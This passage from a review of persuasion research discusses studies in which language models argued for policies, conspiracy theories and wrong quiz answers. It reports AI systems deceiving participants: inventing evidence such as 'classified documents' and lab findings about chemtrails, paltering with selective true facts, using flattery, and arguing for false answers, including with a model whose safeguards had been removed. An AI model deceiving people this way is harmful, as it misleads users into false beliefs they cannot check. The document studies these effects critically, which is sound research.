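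With the information instruction, a smaller share of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, but people heard a larger number of accurate claims. GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the instruction and fewer than 10 without it. Taking 25 and 10 as rough figures, people heard about 16 accurate claims instead of 8, and 9 or 10 inaccurate ones instead of 2. The lower share of accurate claims therefore doesn't show that people were responding to worse reasons.

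The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one large model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information instruction (a difference of −0.73 points, p = 0.16). This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points. The researchers also looked across all the conditions, holding the total number of claims constant so that each extra inaccurate claim replaced an accurate one, and found that more inaccurate claims did not detectably increase persuasion.

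### Expert persuaders and a slower AI

The swap may not have hurt persuasion either. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the 2026 study with elite debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People were also poor at telling them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

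The study covers 18,978 conversations, most of them about ten British policy proposals. The AI used the information strategy that had worked best in the 2025 study. The effects below are measured against a chat about a non-political subject.

| Persuader | Attitude change (pp) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
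| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it had to write at human length and speed, which is part of the evidence that quantity explains its advantage. Its replies shrank from 294 words to 55 and took about 92 seconds instead of less than one. Its fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. People's ratings of how much they learned from it fell by about 12 points on a 0–100 scale, while their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7.

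Across 13 human and AI conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the unconstrained AI's advantage over humans shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant.

But one comparison fits this explanation poorly. Coaching led the debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about 3 to between 4 and 5. The slowed AI made about 12. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI should have beaten the coached debaters, but the difference between them was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The debaters may have chosen better claims, or made up for the smaller number in some other way.

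Slowing the AI also changed more than the number of claims it made. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that its usual long, rapid messages may give people less opportunity to think critically and raise objections. If so, its effects might fade faster than those of human persuaders, because attitudes formed with little thought tend not to last. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect, which is slight evidence against the idea that it had overwhelmed people. But both remaining effects are so small that the comparison is very uncertain.

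### What a larger number of claims can do

The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data why more claims persuade more. Suppose an AI gives someone twelve claims in favour of the 30 km/h limit instead of four. Each claim may strengthen the case a little, or perhaps only one matters to her, say the effect on journey times, and a longer list is more likely to include it. Either way, she is responding to the content of the claims.

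She might instead stop following the details and conclude that anyone with so much to say must be right. The number of claims would then be a peripheral cue, and twelve weak claims would persuade her as much as twelve strong ones. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo also say that a feature of a message can change how much people think about it. A few extra claims might interest her enough to think harder, while thirty could tire her so much that she thinks less.

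Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, suggest that people may learn to treat length as a sign of strength because the compelling messages they have met tended to be longer. Relying on the number of claims makes some sense when arguments take effort to find, since a person with a bad case may run out of things to say. But a language model can produce a dozen claims for either side in seconds, so the number depends mostly on the model and its instructions and is a poor guide to which side is right.

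In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo had people read either three or nine arguments, which were either strong or weak. As Wood and colleagues report, those who seemed to be relying on simple rules agreed more with nine arguments than with three. The number of arguments mattered more when the issue did not affect people personally, and their quality mattered more when it did. More arguments can therefore persuade people who are hardly weighing them, and an experiment that varies only the number of claims will not show whether this happened.

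The concise version of the conspiracy conversations tests the idea that every extra claim helps. It averaged 17.7 claims, compared with 26.2 in the baseline. At 0.30 points per claim, 8.5 fewer claims should have made it about 2.6 points less effective. It was actually 2.7 points more effective after adjustment, with an interval from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more, so a loss of 2.6 points looks unlikely. The 0.30 rate comes from British political issues, where extra claims may matter more. But the result also makes sense if a short reply keeps the claims that answer the believer's own reasons and drops the rest.

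### Adding weak arguments to a strong one

If people only counted arguments, adding weak ones to a strong one should never reduce persuasion. Obermaier and Koch (2024) tested this in *The paradox of argument strength*, with four German-language experiments on local building projects and health checks. In the second experiment, a politician argued for a new railway route. The strong argument was that the route would cut half an hour from a 90-minute journey. The weak ones were that the train would take fewer curves, run more quietly and vibrate less.

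| Proposal | Strong argument alone (1–5) | With weak arguments added | With moderate arguments added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renovating a cultural centre | 3.88 | 4.22 | – |
| New railway route | 3.75 | 3.47 | – |
| Renovating a swimming pool | 4.32 | 4.04 | – |
| Annual health check | 3.56 | 3.11 | 4.07 |

Weak arguments reduced support in three of the four experiments, by the equivalent of 7 to 11 points on a 0–100 scale, but not in the cultural centre experiment. Obermaier and Koch suggest that the weak arguments for the centre, such as replacing broken terrace tiles, were not weak enough, since readers rated them just above the middle of the strength scale. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, then tested it in the health check experiment. There, arguments of moderate strength increased support, while weaker ones, a free video about cholesterol and the chance to see everyday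 life in a hospital, reduced it.

Obermaier and Koch conclude that people add up arguments when the extra ones are moderately strong and average them when the extra ones are weak. Addition alone could also explain the results if weak arguments have negative scores. Suppose a strong argument scores +4, a moderate one +1 and a weak one −1. Adding three moderate arguments to a strong one raises the total from 4 to 7, while adding three weak ones lowers it to 1. Averaging alone would wrongly predict that moderate arguments also reduce support, because they are weaker than the strong one. A weak argument could have a negative score if readers take it as a sign that the speaker has run out of good ones.

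On either account, readers noticed the quality of individual arguments, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen topics in which participants had little at stake. This is good evidence that readers don't simply count arguments, at least in short messages. But the arguments differed mainly in how desirable the promised consequences were, which people notice more easily than poor evidence. The weak arguments also always came before the strong one, and each group had only about 35 to 60 people.

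Participants in these experiments also never had to keep track of more than five arguments. A reader can easily notice that a free video is a poor reason for a health check when it is one of four reasons, but would find it much harder to spot an equally poor reason among 37 claims from an AI. People may therefore judge arguments on their merits in a short message and by their number in a long one, which would reconcile these experiments with the AI results.

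### Separating number from quality

An AI experiment could test this by varying the number and quality of claims independently. Written messages would be easier to control than conversations because researchers could check every claim in advance. They could also keep most of the effect. In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, one tailored message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

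For the speed limit, a model would write twelve good claims and twelve poor ones, all true and all about the same benefits. A good claim might be that injuries fell by a quarter on forty streets with the lower limit and stayed level on forty similar streets without it. The matching poor claim might be that injuries fell by a quarter on one street, in a year when roadworks kept most traffic away. Raters with training in argumentation would confirm that the good claims were stronger before anyone measured persuasion. If each claim takes 25 words, a message with twelve claims is 300 words long. A message with four claims would need 200 words of neutral background to reach the same length, perhaps on how the council makes its decisions.

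Participants would read one of five messages, or no message if they were in the control group. The table shows invented results, in percentage points above the control group, for three ways people might respond.

| Message | People weigh every claim | People count claims | People weigh a few claims but count many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 good claims | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 poor claims | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 12 good claims | 10 | 8 | 9 |
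| 12 poor claims | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 good and 8 poor claims | 5 | 8 | 8 |

If people weigh every claim, the difference in persuasion between strong and weak messages grows from 5 points with four claims to 10 with twelve. If they only count claims, the difference is zero at both lengths. If they weigh claims when there are few but count them when there are many, it shrinks from 5 points to 2. The mixed message is especially informative because adding eight poor claims to four good ones lowers persuasion by 1 point if people weigh every claim but raises it by 4 points if they only count.

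The researchers should also vary whether the limit would apply nearby or in a distant city. Petty and Cacioppo's results suggest that people would be more likely to go by the number of arguments when the limit is distant.

If attitudes have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjustment for initial views, such an experiment would need about 1,570 people per message to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two messages. With six groups, and enough people to compare messages separately for the nearby and distant limits, the total is about 19,000, a quarter of the number in the 2025 study.

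The result would still be ambiguous if good and poor claims were equally persuasive. People may be counting the claims, or they may be weighing each one and failing to see what is wrong with the poor ones, as many of the Dutch students did. A separate group of readers should therefore rate the claims one at a time. If these readers cannot tell good claims from poor ones, the claims are unsuitable for testing whether people count.

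Adding two groups would measure the cue more directly. Both would read the same four good claims, but one would first learn that the AI had found twelve reasons for the limit and was showing four of them. Any extra support in that group would have to come from the stated number of reasons.

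## AI arguing for conspiracy theories, with and without an instruction to be truthful

In the 2025 experiment with 19 models, replacing accurate claims with inaccurate ones made no detectable difference to persuasion. Those conversations were about British policies, where each side can usually find plenty of true evidence, so an invented statistic may persuade no better than the real one it replaces. An AI arguing that NASA staged the moon landings has much less true evidence to use, so an instruction to be accurate should weaken its case more.

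In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested an instruction to be truthful. Across four studies, 3,996 American adults each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated a one-sentence summary of it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people who rated it between 25 and 75 took part. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to talk with an AI that argued either for or against the theory. Participants then rated the same sentence again. In the first three studies, half the conversations lasted less than six minutes.

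All three of those studies used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Study 1 used a version whose safeguards had been removed, and Study 2 used the standard one. In both, the instructions told the AI to make the most compelling case it could and allowed it to invent evidence. Study 3 used the standard model again but withdrew that permission and required accurate, truthful arguments. An earlier version of the paper gives these averages:

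| Study | Belief change, AI arguing for | Belief change, AI arguing against | Accuracy, arguing for | Accuracy, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 | 70 | 79 |
| 2: standard model | +11.9 | −12.9 | 77 | 89 |
| 3: standard model told to be truthful | +4.8 | −11.2 | 90 | 91 |

Accuracy here is the average of the scores, from 0 to 100, that another AI system gave the claims after checking them online. In the July 2026 version of the paper, only specific, checkable claims were scored. That version reports an accuracy of 67.5 in Study 2 and 85.6 in Study 3 for the AI arguing for the theory, and a 4.55-point rise in belief in Study 3.

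### Arguing for a theory and arguing against it

In Studies 1 and 2, the AI was about as persuasive when it argued for a conspiracy theory as when it argued against it, although its claims for the theory were less accurate. The two groups heard arguments for opposite positions, so this isn't a strong–weak test, and the result can't be counted as a strong–weak difference of zero, even if accuracy is the standard of quality.

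Comparing an AI that argues for a theory with one that argues against it could hide a real response to better reasons. Participants had picked theories they found partly believable, so they may have resisted an AI that challenged their suspicions more than one that supported them. If so, the AI arguing against the theory needed better arguments to be equally persuasive. The theories also varied. Costello and colleagues use conspiracy theories as a stand-in for false claims, but they acknowledge that some turn out to be true, and their screening accepted loosely related ideas such as sightings of mysterious animals.

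In this comparison, true conclusions had no built-in advantage on average when an AI argued for them. The AI arguing against the theory did produce more very large changes in Study 1, moving 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 8% for the AI arguing in favour. Some of that gap may come from the scale, since someone who starts at 70 has room to fall by 40 points but not to rise by that much. The average starting point was 55, so probably more people had room for a large fall than for a large rise.

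Study 4 gave the instructions from the first two studies to four newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, all with their developers' default safeguards. These models may decline to argue for a conspiracy theory or may argue against it, so the researchers scored attempts to persuade separately from outright refusals. A model that often declines will have a small average effect however good its arguments are, so any ranking of the models will partly reflect their willingness to argue as instructed. The newer models also wrote about twice as much per conversation as standard GPT-4o. None of them received the truth instruction, so Study 4 does not test how accuracy affects persuasion when the position stays the same.

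### The same side with and without the instruction

The better comparison is between the AI that argued for the theory in Study 2 and the AI that argued for the theory in Study 3. The model and the side are the same, and the instructions differ. Accuracy rose from 67.5 to 85.6, and the rise in belief shrank from 11.9 points to 4.55. If accuracy is the standard of argument quality, Study 3 is the strong version, and the strong–weak difference is

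4.55 − 11.9 = −7.35 points.

More accurate arguments persuaded people less, and by a wide margin.

Part of this comes from the AI failing to argue for the theory, rather than from how people weigh arguments. It failed in about 15% of the Study 3 conversations in which it was supposed to do so. Costello and colleagues read 60 of these and found that the AI often opened in favour of the theory, then began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points on average in such conversations. They should count in any estimate of how well the instruction works as a safeguard, but they break the rule that both versions must argue for the same position.

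When the researchers counted only conversations in which the AI argued for the theory, it kept 64% of its persuasive effect, a rise of about 7.6 points if the starting figure is 11.9. So refusals and changes of side account for about 3 of the 7.35 points that the instruction removed, and less effective arguing accounts for the other 4.3.

(The earlier version of the paper describes the second part as a 67% reduction, but its own averages point to 67% being what remained. If 15% of conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points and the overall average was still a rise of 4.8, the rest must have raised belief by about 8 points, or roughly two-thirds of 11.9.)

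Leaving out the refusals creates a different problem, because the AI probably refused most often on the theories with the least true evidence behind them. The remaining Study 3 conversations would then be about theories that are easier to defend, while the Study 2 average includes both easy and hard ones. The 64% therefore likely overestimates how well accurate arguments would work for the same set of theories.

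The researchers also recruited the samples for Study 2 and Study 3 separately instead of randomly assigning people to one or the other, and the average age was 59 in one sample and 48 in the other. They had not preregistered Study 3 separately, so they call its results exploratory. But the AI arguing against the theory was nearly as effective in Study 3 as in Study 2 (11.2 points compared with 12.9), so the Study 3 sample was not simply harder to persuade in general. It might still have been harder to persuade of conspiracies, though a gap that large would be surprising.

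The new instruction may also have changed more than accuracy. It told the model to aim for both truthfulness and persuasion, when before it had only to persuade. A model with two aims might hedge more or sound less certain, and people might respond to that. The AI arguing against the theory received the same instruction and lost little of its persuasiveness, but it had less reason to hedge. Randomly assigning people within one study to an AI with or without the instruction would remove the doubts about the samples. Checking the tone of the messages would help address the doubt about hedging.

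### How true claims can make a weak case

Accuracy is only one part of argument quality, so a negative difference doesn't necessarily mean that people reason badly or prefer falsehoods. Costello and colleagues distinguish local truth, the accuracy of each separate claim, from global truth, the accuracy of the overall picture that the claims create. A message can make mostly accurate claims and still create a largely inaccurate picture.

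One Study 1 conversation was about chemtrails. In this participant's version of the theory, the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The AI cited "classified documents" and said independent laboratories had found barium, aluminium and strontium in air samples. The participant's belief rose from 49 to 99.

Even if the aluminium finding is genuine, it is very weak evidence for the theory. Soil is full of aluminium and wind carries dust, so air samples would contain some whether or not anyone was spraying. A government order to begin spraying would be strong evidence, because such a document would be far more likely to exist if the programme did.

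The Bayesian formula from the email experiment puts rough numbers on this. A person who gives the theory a 49% chance has odds of about 0.96 to 1. Say that the aluminium finding is 1.1 times as probable if the theory is true as if it is false, and the government order 50 times as probable. (Both ratios are invented.)

- After the aluminium finding, the odds are 0.96 × 1.1 ≈ 1.06, or a 51% chance.
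- After the government order, the odds are 0.96 × 50 = 48, or a 98% chance.

The order would be a stronger argument than the aluminium, but it does not exist. An AI instructed to be truthful cannot cite the order, so it has to argue from the aluminium.

An argument's merit therefore depends on whether its claims are true and on how strongly they would support the conclusion if they were. Accuracy scores measure only whether the claims are true. More accurate arguments for a false theory tend to support it less, because few true facts strongly support it, while there is no limit to the false claims that would. The truth instruction made the case more accurate and probably lowered its apparent support. People who could not check the claims but did weigh what they implied would have been less persuaded as a result, which matches what happened in Study 3.

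This also fits the results for the AI arguing against the theories. That AI was already fairly accurate in Study 2 and had good true evidence available, so forbidding it to make things up did little to reduce its persuasiveness. It also fits the British experiments, where a model could replace a false claim with an equally useful true one.

However, nobody has confirmed the explanation by measuring apparent support. To measure it, raters would have to assume each claim is true and judge how strongly it supports the theory, without knowing whether it came from Study 2 or Study 3. If the Study 3 claims scored just as high, the fall in persuasion would need another cause.

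Even when instructed to be truthful, the AI raised belief in the conspiracy theory when it argued for it. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. The AI can select suspicious details, leave out the context that explains them, and place two true facts side by side so that one seems to have caused the other. For example, it could say that a witness died within a year of testifying but leave out that he was 91.

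Falsehoods do not seem to have been essential in the other studies either. In Study 1, about 80% of the claims in favour of the theories scored at least 40 out of 100 for accuracy. The quarter of conversations with the highest average accuracy raised belief by 13.4 points, almost the same as the overall 13.7. In Study 2, the most accurate quarter raised belief by 9.7 points, compared with 11.9 overall. However, these conversations were not a random selection, because accuracy varied with the topic, and an AI can be both more accurate and more convincing about a theory that has some truth to it. This makes them weaker evidence about the effect of accuracy than the comparison between Studies 2 and 3.

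### The less accurate side seemed stronger

After the conversation, participants rated the AI's arguments from 1 (extremely weak) to 5 (extremely strong). In Study 1, the AI arguing for the theory averaged 4.11 and the AI arguing against it 3.84. The gap in Study 2 was similar. In both studies, participants rated the arguments as stronger on the side with the lower accuracy score.

The position changed here too, so people may have been rating how much they liked the conclusion. They rated the AI that supported the theory as more collaborative. Costello and colleagues think this may be because it affirmed a suspicion that participants already partly held. Participants also said it told them more that was new to them (6.15 against 5.14 on a ten-point scale). This is to be expected from an AI allowed to make things up, since they could not have heard of documents it had just invented.

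One analysis in the July version of the paper seems to contradict this. It pools conversations in which the AI followed its instructions, combines four ratings (argument strength, new information, lack of bias and collaboration) into a single score, and reports that the AI arguing against the theory did better. Studies 1 and 2 are unlikely to explain the reversal, because in each of them three of the four ratings favoured the AI arguing for the theory and the fourth hardly differed. Leaving out the conversations in which the AI disobeyed would also make little difference, because Study 1 had almost none. The reversal could come from the other studies, or the reported direction may be wrong. The abstract and the discussion both say that people rated the AI arguing for the theory more favourably.

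The separate ratings are more useful than the pooled score for judging argument strength, since an AI can be friendly and informative and still argue badly. It would be even more useful to compare the strength ratings for the AI arguing for the theory with and without the truth instruction. If people who heard the accurate version rated its arguments as weaker, that would support the idea that they noticed how little the true claims proved.

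### Stafford's good news

In *Language models are persuasive*, a newsletter post from December 2025, the psychologist Stafford calls the research "good news for human rationality", though many people find persuasive AI alarming. He was writing about the 19-model experiment and a study of election conversations, before the conspiracy paper appeared. In both studies, he says, most of the persuasion came from evidence and argument, and less came from psychological techniques. On this view, language models persuade people in the same way that other people do.

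Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) quotes a later post in which Stafford argues that, if persuasion depends on evidence, an AI can persuade people only of views that the facts could reasonably support.

The conspiracy studies challenge this step more than any other. Costello and colleagues call the process "truth-blind" on the receiver's side, because people responded to the AI's case for a theory about as much as to its case against. Persuasion may well require evidence, but invented evidence was enough in Studies 1 and 2. Reality limited what the AI could persuade people of only in Study 3, when its instructions stopped it from making things up, and whoever writes the instructions can remove that limit.

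Stafford anticipates part of this. He describes a pessimistic scenario where each side invents the facts it cannot find, and he compares the persuasive models' behaviour to "bullshit" in the philosophical sense, speech chosen for how it sounds, regardless of whether it is true. He replies that people trust models only provisionally and will stop believing them if they start telling lies, just as the existence of books full of lies has not made readers believe every book.

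The trust ratings give this reply little support in the short run. In Study 1, trust in AI rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale after a conversation in favour of the theory and by 0.37 after one against it, so the less accurate AI gained more trust. But participants gave those ratings before anyone told them that the AI might have misled them, and Stafford's claim is about people who find out. Finding out is difficult when an AI invents a laboratory report for one person in a private conversation, because nobody else will see the report and expose it, as a reviewer can expose the errors in a book to its many readers.

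His claim that people who hear one side will usually hear the other is better supported. In the first three studies, everyone who had talked to the AI arguing for the theory then learned that it might have used false information, and talked to a second AI that had the transcript and corrected the false claims. In Study 1, belief fell by 17.7 points and ended 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In Study 2, it fell by 14.6 points and ended 3.2 points below. Outside an experiment, however, nobody arranges a second conversation or announces that the first one was misleading.

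### Responding to a reason that isn't there

Whether these people were responding to reasons depends on what counts as a reason. Suppose a driver turns back after seeing a sign saying that the bridge ahead is closed, but the bridge is open and some teenagers put the sign there as a joke. She has no actual reason to turn back, because no fact about the bridge counts in favour of it. But turning back is still sensible, because she has an apparent reason, something that would be a good reason if things were as they seemed.

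The participant who heard about classified documents was in a similar position. If the documents existed, they would be a good reason to believe in chemtrails. If a weaker claim would have raised her belief less, she was responding to apparent reasons, which is what reason-responsive means in the strong–weak test. But her belief would have risen just as much whether or not the documents were real, so she was not responding to the actual reasons.

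"Truth-blind" accurately describes this second failure, but it can suggest something worse than the studies show. Nobody can tell a true report from an identically worded false one by reading it. Someone who believes an astronomer about the distance to a star is truth-blind in the same way. Participants also had little time to check what the AI said. By the researchers' earlier count, it made about 40 factual claims per conversation, or around seven a minute, and few people would look up even one.

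A harsher view is that participants should have discounted claims from a source they had no reason to trust. If an AI would mention secret documents whether or not they existed, its mentioning them is not evidence that they exist, and the ratio in the Bayesian formula should be close to 1. How much trust was reasonable depends on what participants knew. The consent form warned that information in the study might not be accurate, but the instructions described the AI as an assistant, and most people have found AI assistants to be usually right.

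The corrections are some evidence that people were following apparent reasons. If the AI had persuaded them through charm or a confident tone, much of the effect should have remained after they were told that its evidence was false, but all of it disappeared. However, the correction also presented new facts and made clear what the researchers thought participants ought to believe. Belief also fell below its starting point, which withdrawing the evidence cannot by itself explain. Perhaps people took the AI's reliance on made-up evidence as a sign that the theory was weak, or perhaps the second AI was persuasive too.

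A cleaner test would vary truth and apparent support separately. In the speed limit example, a researcher could take a strong claim, such as that injuries fell on forty streets compared with forty similar ones, and a weak claim, such as one resident's impression that traffic has slowed. She would write each claim twice, once about a city where it is true and once about a city where it is false. If people respond to apparent reasons, the strong claims will persuade more than the weak ones, and the false claims will persuade as well as the true ones.

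She could then give half the participants a search engine and ten minutes to use it. If the false versions no longer persuaded that group, this would show that people respond to actual reasons when they can find them. If the false versions still persuaded them because hardly anyone searched, truth-blindness would be partly a choice, and Costello and colleagues' worry would seem better founded than Stafford's optimism. She would need to tell all participants afterwards which claims were false.

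### Deception that works through reasoning

If people were following apparent reasons, the AI relied on their rational capacities rather than bypassing them. Inventing a laboratory finding is pointless unless the listener can work out what it would imply, so someone unable to reason about evidence would have been harder to fool.

The wrong done to them is deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists exaggerating an option's advantages as a tactic for someone who has run out of reasons but will not use force, and exaggeration works only on a person who cares about advantages. *Interpersonal Manipulation* says the most influential account of manipulation treats it as a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make people violate what the manipulator regards as the norms of belief, desire or emotion. The paper criticises this account but credits it with avoiding the counterexamples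 that undermined the bypassing view.

The trickery account easily covers invented evidence, since beliefs are supposed to be true and the inventor is trying to produce a false one. It also covers paltering, which misleads people using only accurate statements. A person is supposed to form beliefs in light of all the relevant evidence, and the palterer deliberately leaves some of it out. As Costello and colleagues note, fact-checkers who go through the conversation claim by claim will find nothing to correct.

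It is less clear who the deceiver is. The trickery account depends on what the manipulator thinks, and it is debatable whether a language model thinks anything about the norms of belief. Costello and colleagues infer that the deception was at least partly deliberate, because the model could avoid false claims when told to. This suggests that the model could often tell true claims from false ones, but it doesn't establish that the model meant to mislead anyone. The account doesn't need that assumption here, because the people who wrote the model's instructions knew what they were asking it to do.

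The same standard applies to the AI arguing against conspiracy theories. In Studies 1 and 2, its instructions also allowed it to invent evidence, and in Study 1, 10% of its claims scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy. Someone who stopped believing in chemtrails because of an invented laboratory result would be right about chemtrails but would still believe the invented result. In the first three studies, the researchers gave a correction only to people who had heard the case for a theory. In Study 4, they gave it to both groups.

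## AI advisers on questions with known answers

The conspiracy experiments relied on an AI system to score the accuracy of each claim, and some of the theories could have been true. Questions in physics, logic and probability avoid both problems. Suppose a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. Many people say the jar was half full on day 5, but the answer is day 9, because one more doubling fills it. A researcher can work out the answer without relying on readers' reactions, which also avoids the circularity of the exam studies.

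She also knows that every argument for day 5 must contain a mistake, because an argument with true premises and no faulty steps cannot reach a false conclusion. If people notice such mistakes, an adviser should persuade them more often when it argues for the right answer than when it argues for the wrong one, and this difference is called the truth advantage.

### Advisers with good and bad records

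*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 30 two-choice questions, including the one about sourdough. The questions were hard enough that students in a pilot got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

Participants answered all 30 questions, rated their confidence in each answer, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The researchers gave the adviser an answer to defend and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, to establish a track record. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Participants who received feedback learned the correct answer after each conversation.

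The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments. In the fourth, it was either GPT-5 or another participant. The table shows how often people adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Average confidence beforehand | Adviser always right so far | Half right | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
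| 3 | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | – |

When people received feedback, they learned to rely less on an AI that kept giving wrong answers. Without feedback, the AI's record made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35).

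Jones and colleagues describe the 67% and 21% as levels of trust, but in both cases the advice was wrong. The fifth question in Experiment 3 was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. When an adviser with a perfect record disagreed with them, 67% of people gave up a correct answer of which they had typically been almost certain. Deferring to such an adviser may be sensible, but these people were responding to its record rather than its reasons.

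Other participants in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line hint stating the AI's answer. In the fifth round, wrong hints persuaded 17% of people, while conversations with the AI persuaded 42%. The AI's explanations therefore persuaded many more people, even though they all defended wrong answers. Across the experiments, flattery predicted the AI's success and mathematical argument did not. But the researchers did not randomly assign either one, so the AI may have flattered people who were already starting to agree with it.

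### When the truth had an advantage

In Experiment 1, the AI persuaded people in 76% of the final conversations in which it was right and 82% of those in which it was wrong, a difference well within chance. Experiment 2 also found no advantage for being right in the final conversations. In both experiments, participants had been very unsure about the final question.

Experiment 4 used questions that people had answered confidently, and advisers succeeded more often when they were right. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong (p = 0.06). Human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when they were right and 33% when they were wrong.

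Jones and colleagues then pooled 677 conversations in which an AI disagreed with the participant and its record could not give away whether it was right. It persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. The advantage depended heavily on how confident people had been:

| Participant's first answer | AI's estimated success at 50% confidence | AI's estimated success at 90% confidence |
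|---|---|---|
| Wrong, so the AI argued for the truth | 83% | 77% |
| Right, so the AI argued for a falsehood | 82% | 60% |
| Truth advantage | 1 point | 17 points |

Confidence protected people much more when they were right, probably because someone who is confidently right often knows why, which helps her find the mistake in an argument against her. But someone who simply remembers the answer, such as that two people in a room of 23 probably share a birthday, can ignore the AI's argument without looking for its mistake.

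The hints help to separate these explanations. In the first four rounds of Experiment 3, among people who got no feedback, right hints changed 25% of opposing answers and wrong hints changed 32%. In conversations, right advisers changed 81% and wrong advisers changed 48%. If people were only checking the AI's answer against what they already knew, right hints should also have changed more answers than wrong ones. Being right helped only when the adviser had to explain its answer, which is the best evidence in these experiments that people responded to the merits of the arguments. The adviser in those rounds was either always right or always wrong, so its record could have contributed, but elsewhere an adviser's record seemed to have no effect without feedback.

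Part of the advantage also comes from the AI giving up. It abandoned its position in 8% of conversations where it had to defend a wrong answer, and in only 1 of 1,467 where it had to defend a right one. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5 in the sourdough puzzle, it gave up 54% of the time. Excluding the conversations where the AI gave up left the pooled advantage smaller and just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053), but the link with confidence grew stronger. This exclusion may be too strict, since the AI could sometimes have given up in response to a good objection.

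People mostly ask an AI about things they are unsure of, and on those questions correct answers were hardly more persuasive than wrong ones. Confidence is also not a reliable sign of knowledge, since 45% of the initial answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

### Whether a bad record makes people think harder

Before Experiment 1, Jones and colleagues registered two predictions about the truth advantage. The first drew on the elaboration likelihood model. They expected people to defer to an adviser that had always been right and to think for themselves with one that had made mistakes. More thinking should make argument quality matter more, so the truth advantage should be larger with an adviser that had been wrong half the time or every time.

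They also expected a larger advantage with an adviser that was right half the time than with one that was never right. A person whose adviser is always wrong can just pick the other answer without thinking about the argument.

The results below are differences in the truth advantage, which is measured by how far people's confidence moved towards the adviser's answer. All three should have been positive.

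| Comparison | Difference in truth advantage (points) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Half right minus always right | 13.9 | 0.30 |
| Never right minus always right | −27.8 | 0.04 |
| Half right minus never right | 36.8 | 0.02 |

The first prediction failed. One of its two comparisons was inconclusive, and the other showed a significant difference in the opposite direction. The second prediction had more support, though the result for whether people switched answers fell just short of significance (p = 0.053). Both significant differences involve the adviser that was never right, and the analysis included only 36 final conversations with that adviser, so a few unusual conversations could have produced both.

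Experiment 1 was also poorly suited to detecting the effect, because careful thought requires ability as well as motivation. An AI's bad record might motivate someone to examine its argument about a helium balloon in an accelerating car, but she may not find the flaw if she doesn't know which way the balloon will move (it moves forwards). Experiment 4 dealt with confident answers and varied both the AI's record and whether its final answer was right, so its data would provide a fairer test.

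Another result seems to support the elaboration likelihood model. In the first three experiments, participants answered three questions about how much they enjoy thinking, a trait called need for cognition. The AI was about 4 percentage points less likely to persuade people who scored one standard deviation higher. It was no less likely to persuade people who said they had studied physics, logic or probability.

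However, the model predicts that people who enjoy thinking will not only resist bad arguments more but also accept good ones more, which would give them a larger truth advantage. The analysis adjusted for whether the AI was right, but it estimated a single effect of need for cognition on persuasion, which plain stubbornness could produce. In the first study of Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), access to an AI assistant raised accuracy on reasoning questions by 25 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. People with less need for cognition deferred to it more. Someone who defers less whether the AI is right or wrong avoids some of the harm but also gives up some of the help.

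### Truthful and deceptive persuasion in a paid quiz

Participants in Jones and colleagues' first three experiments were students with no financial reason to answer correctly. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz and paid human persuaders for success. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer.

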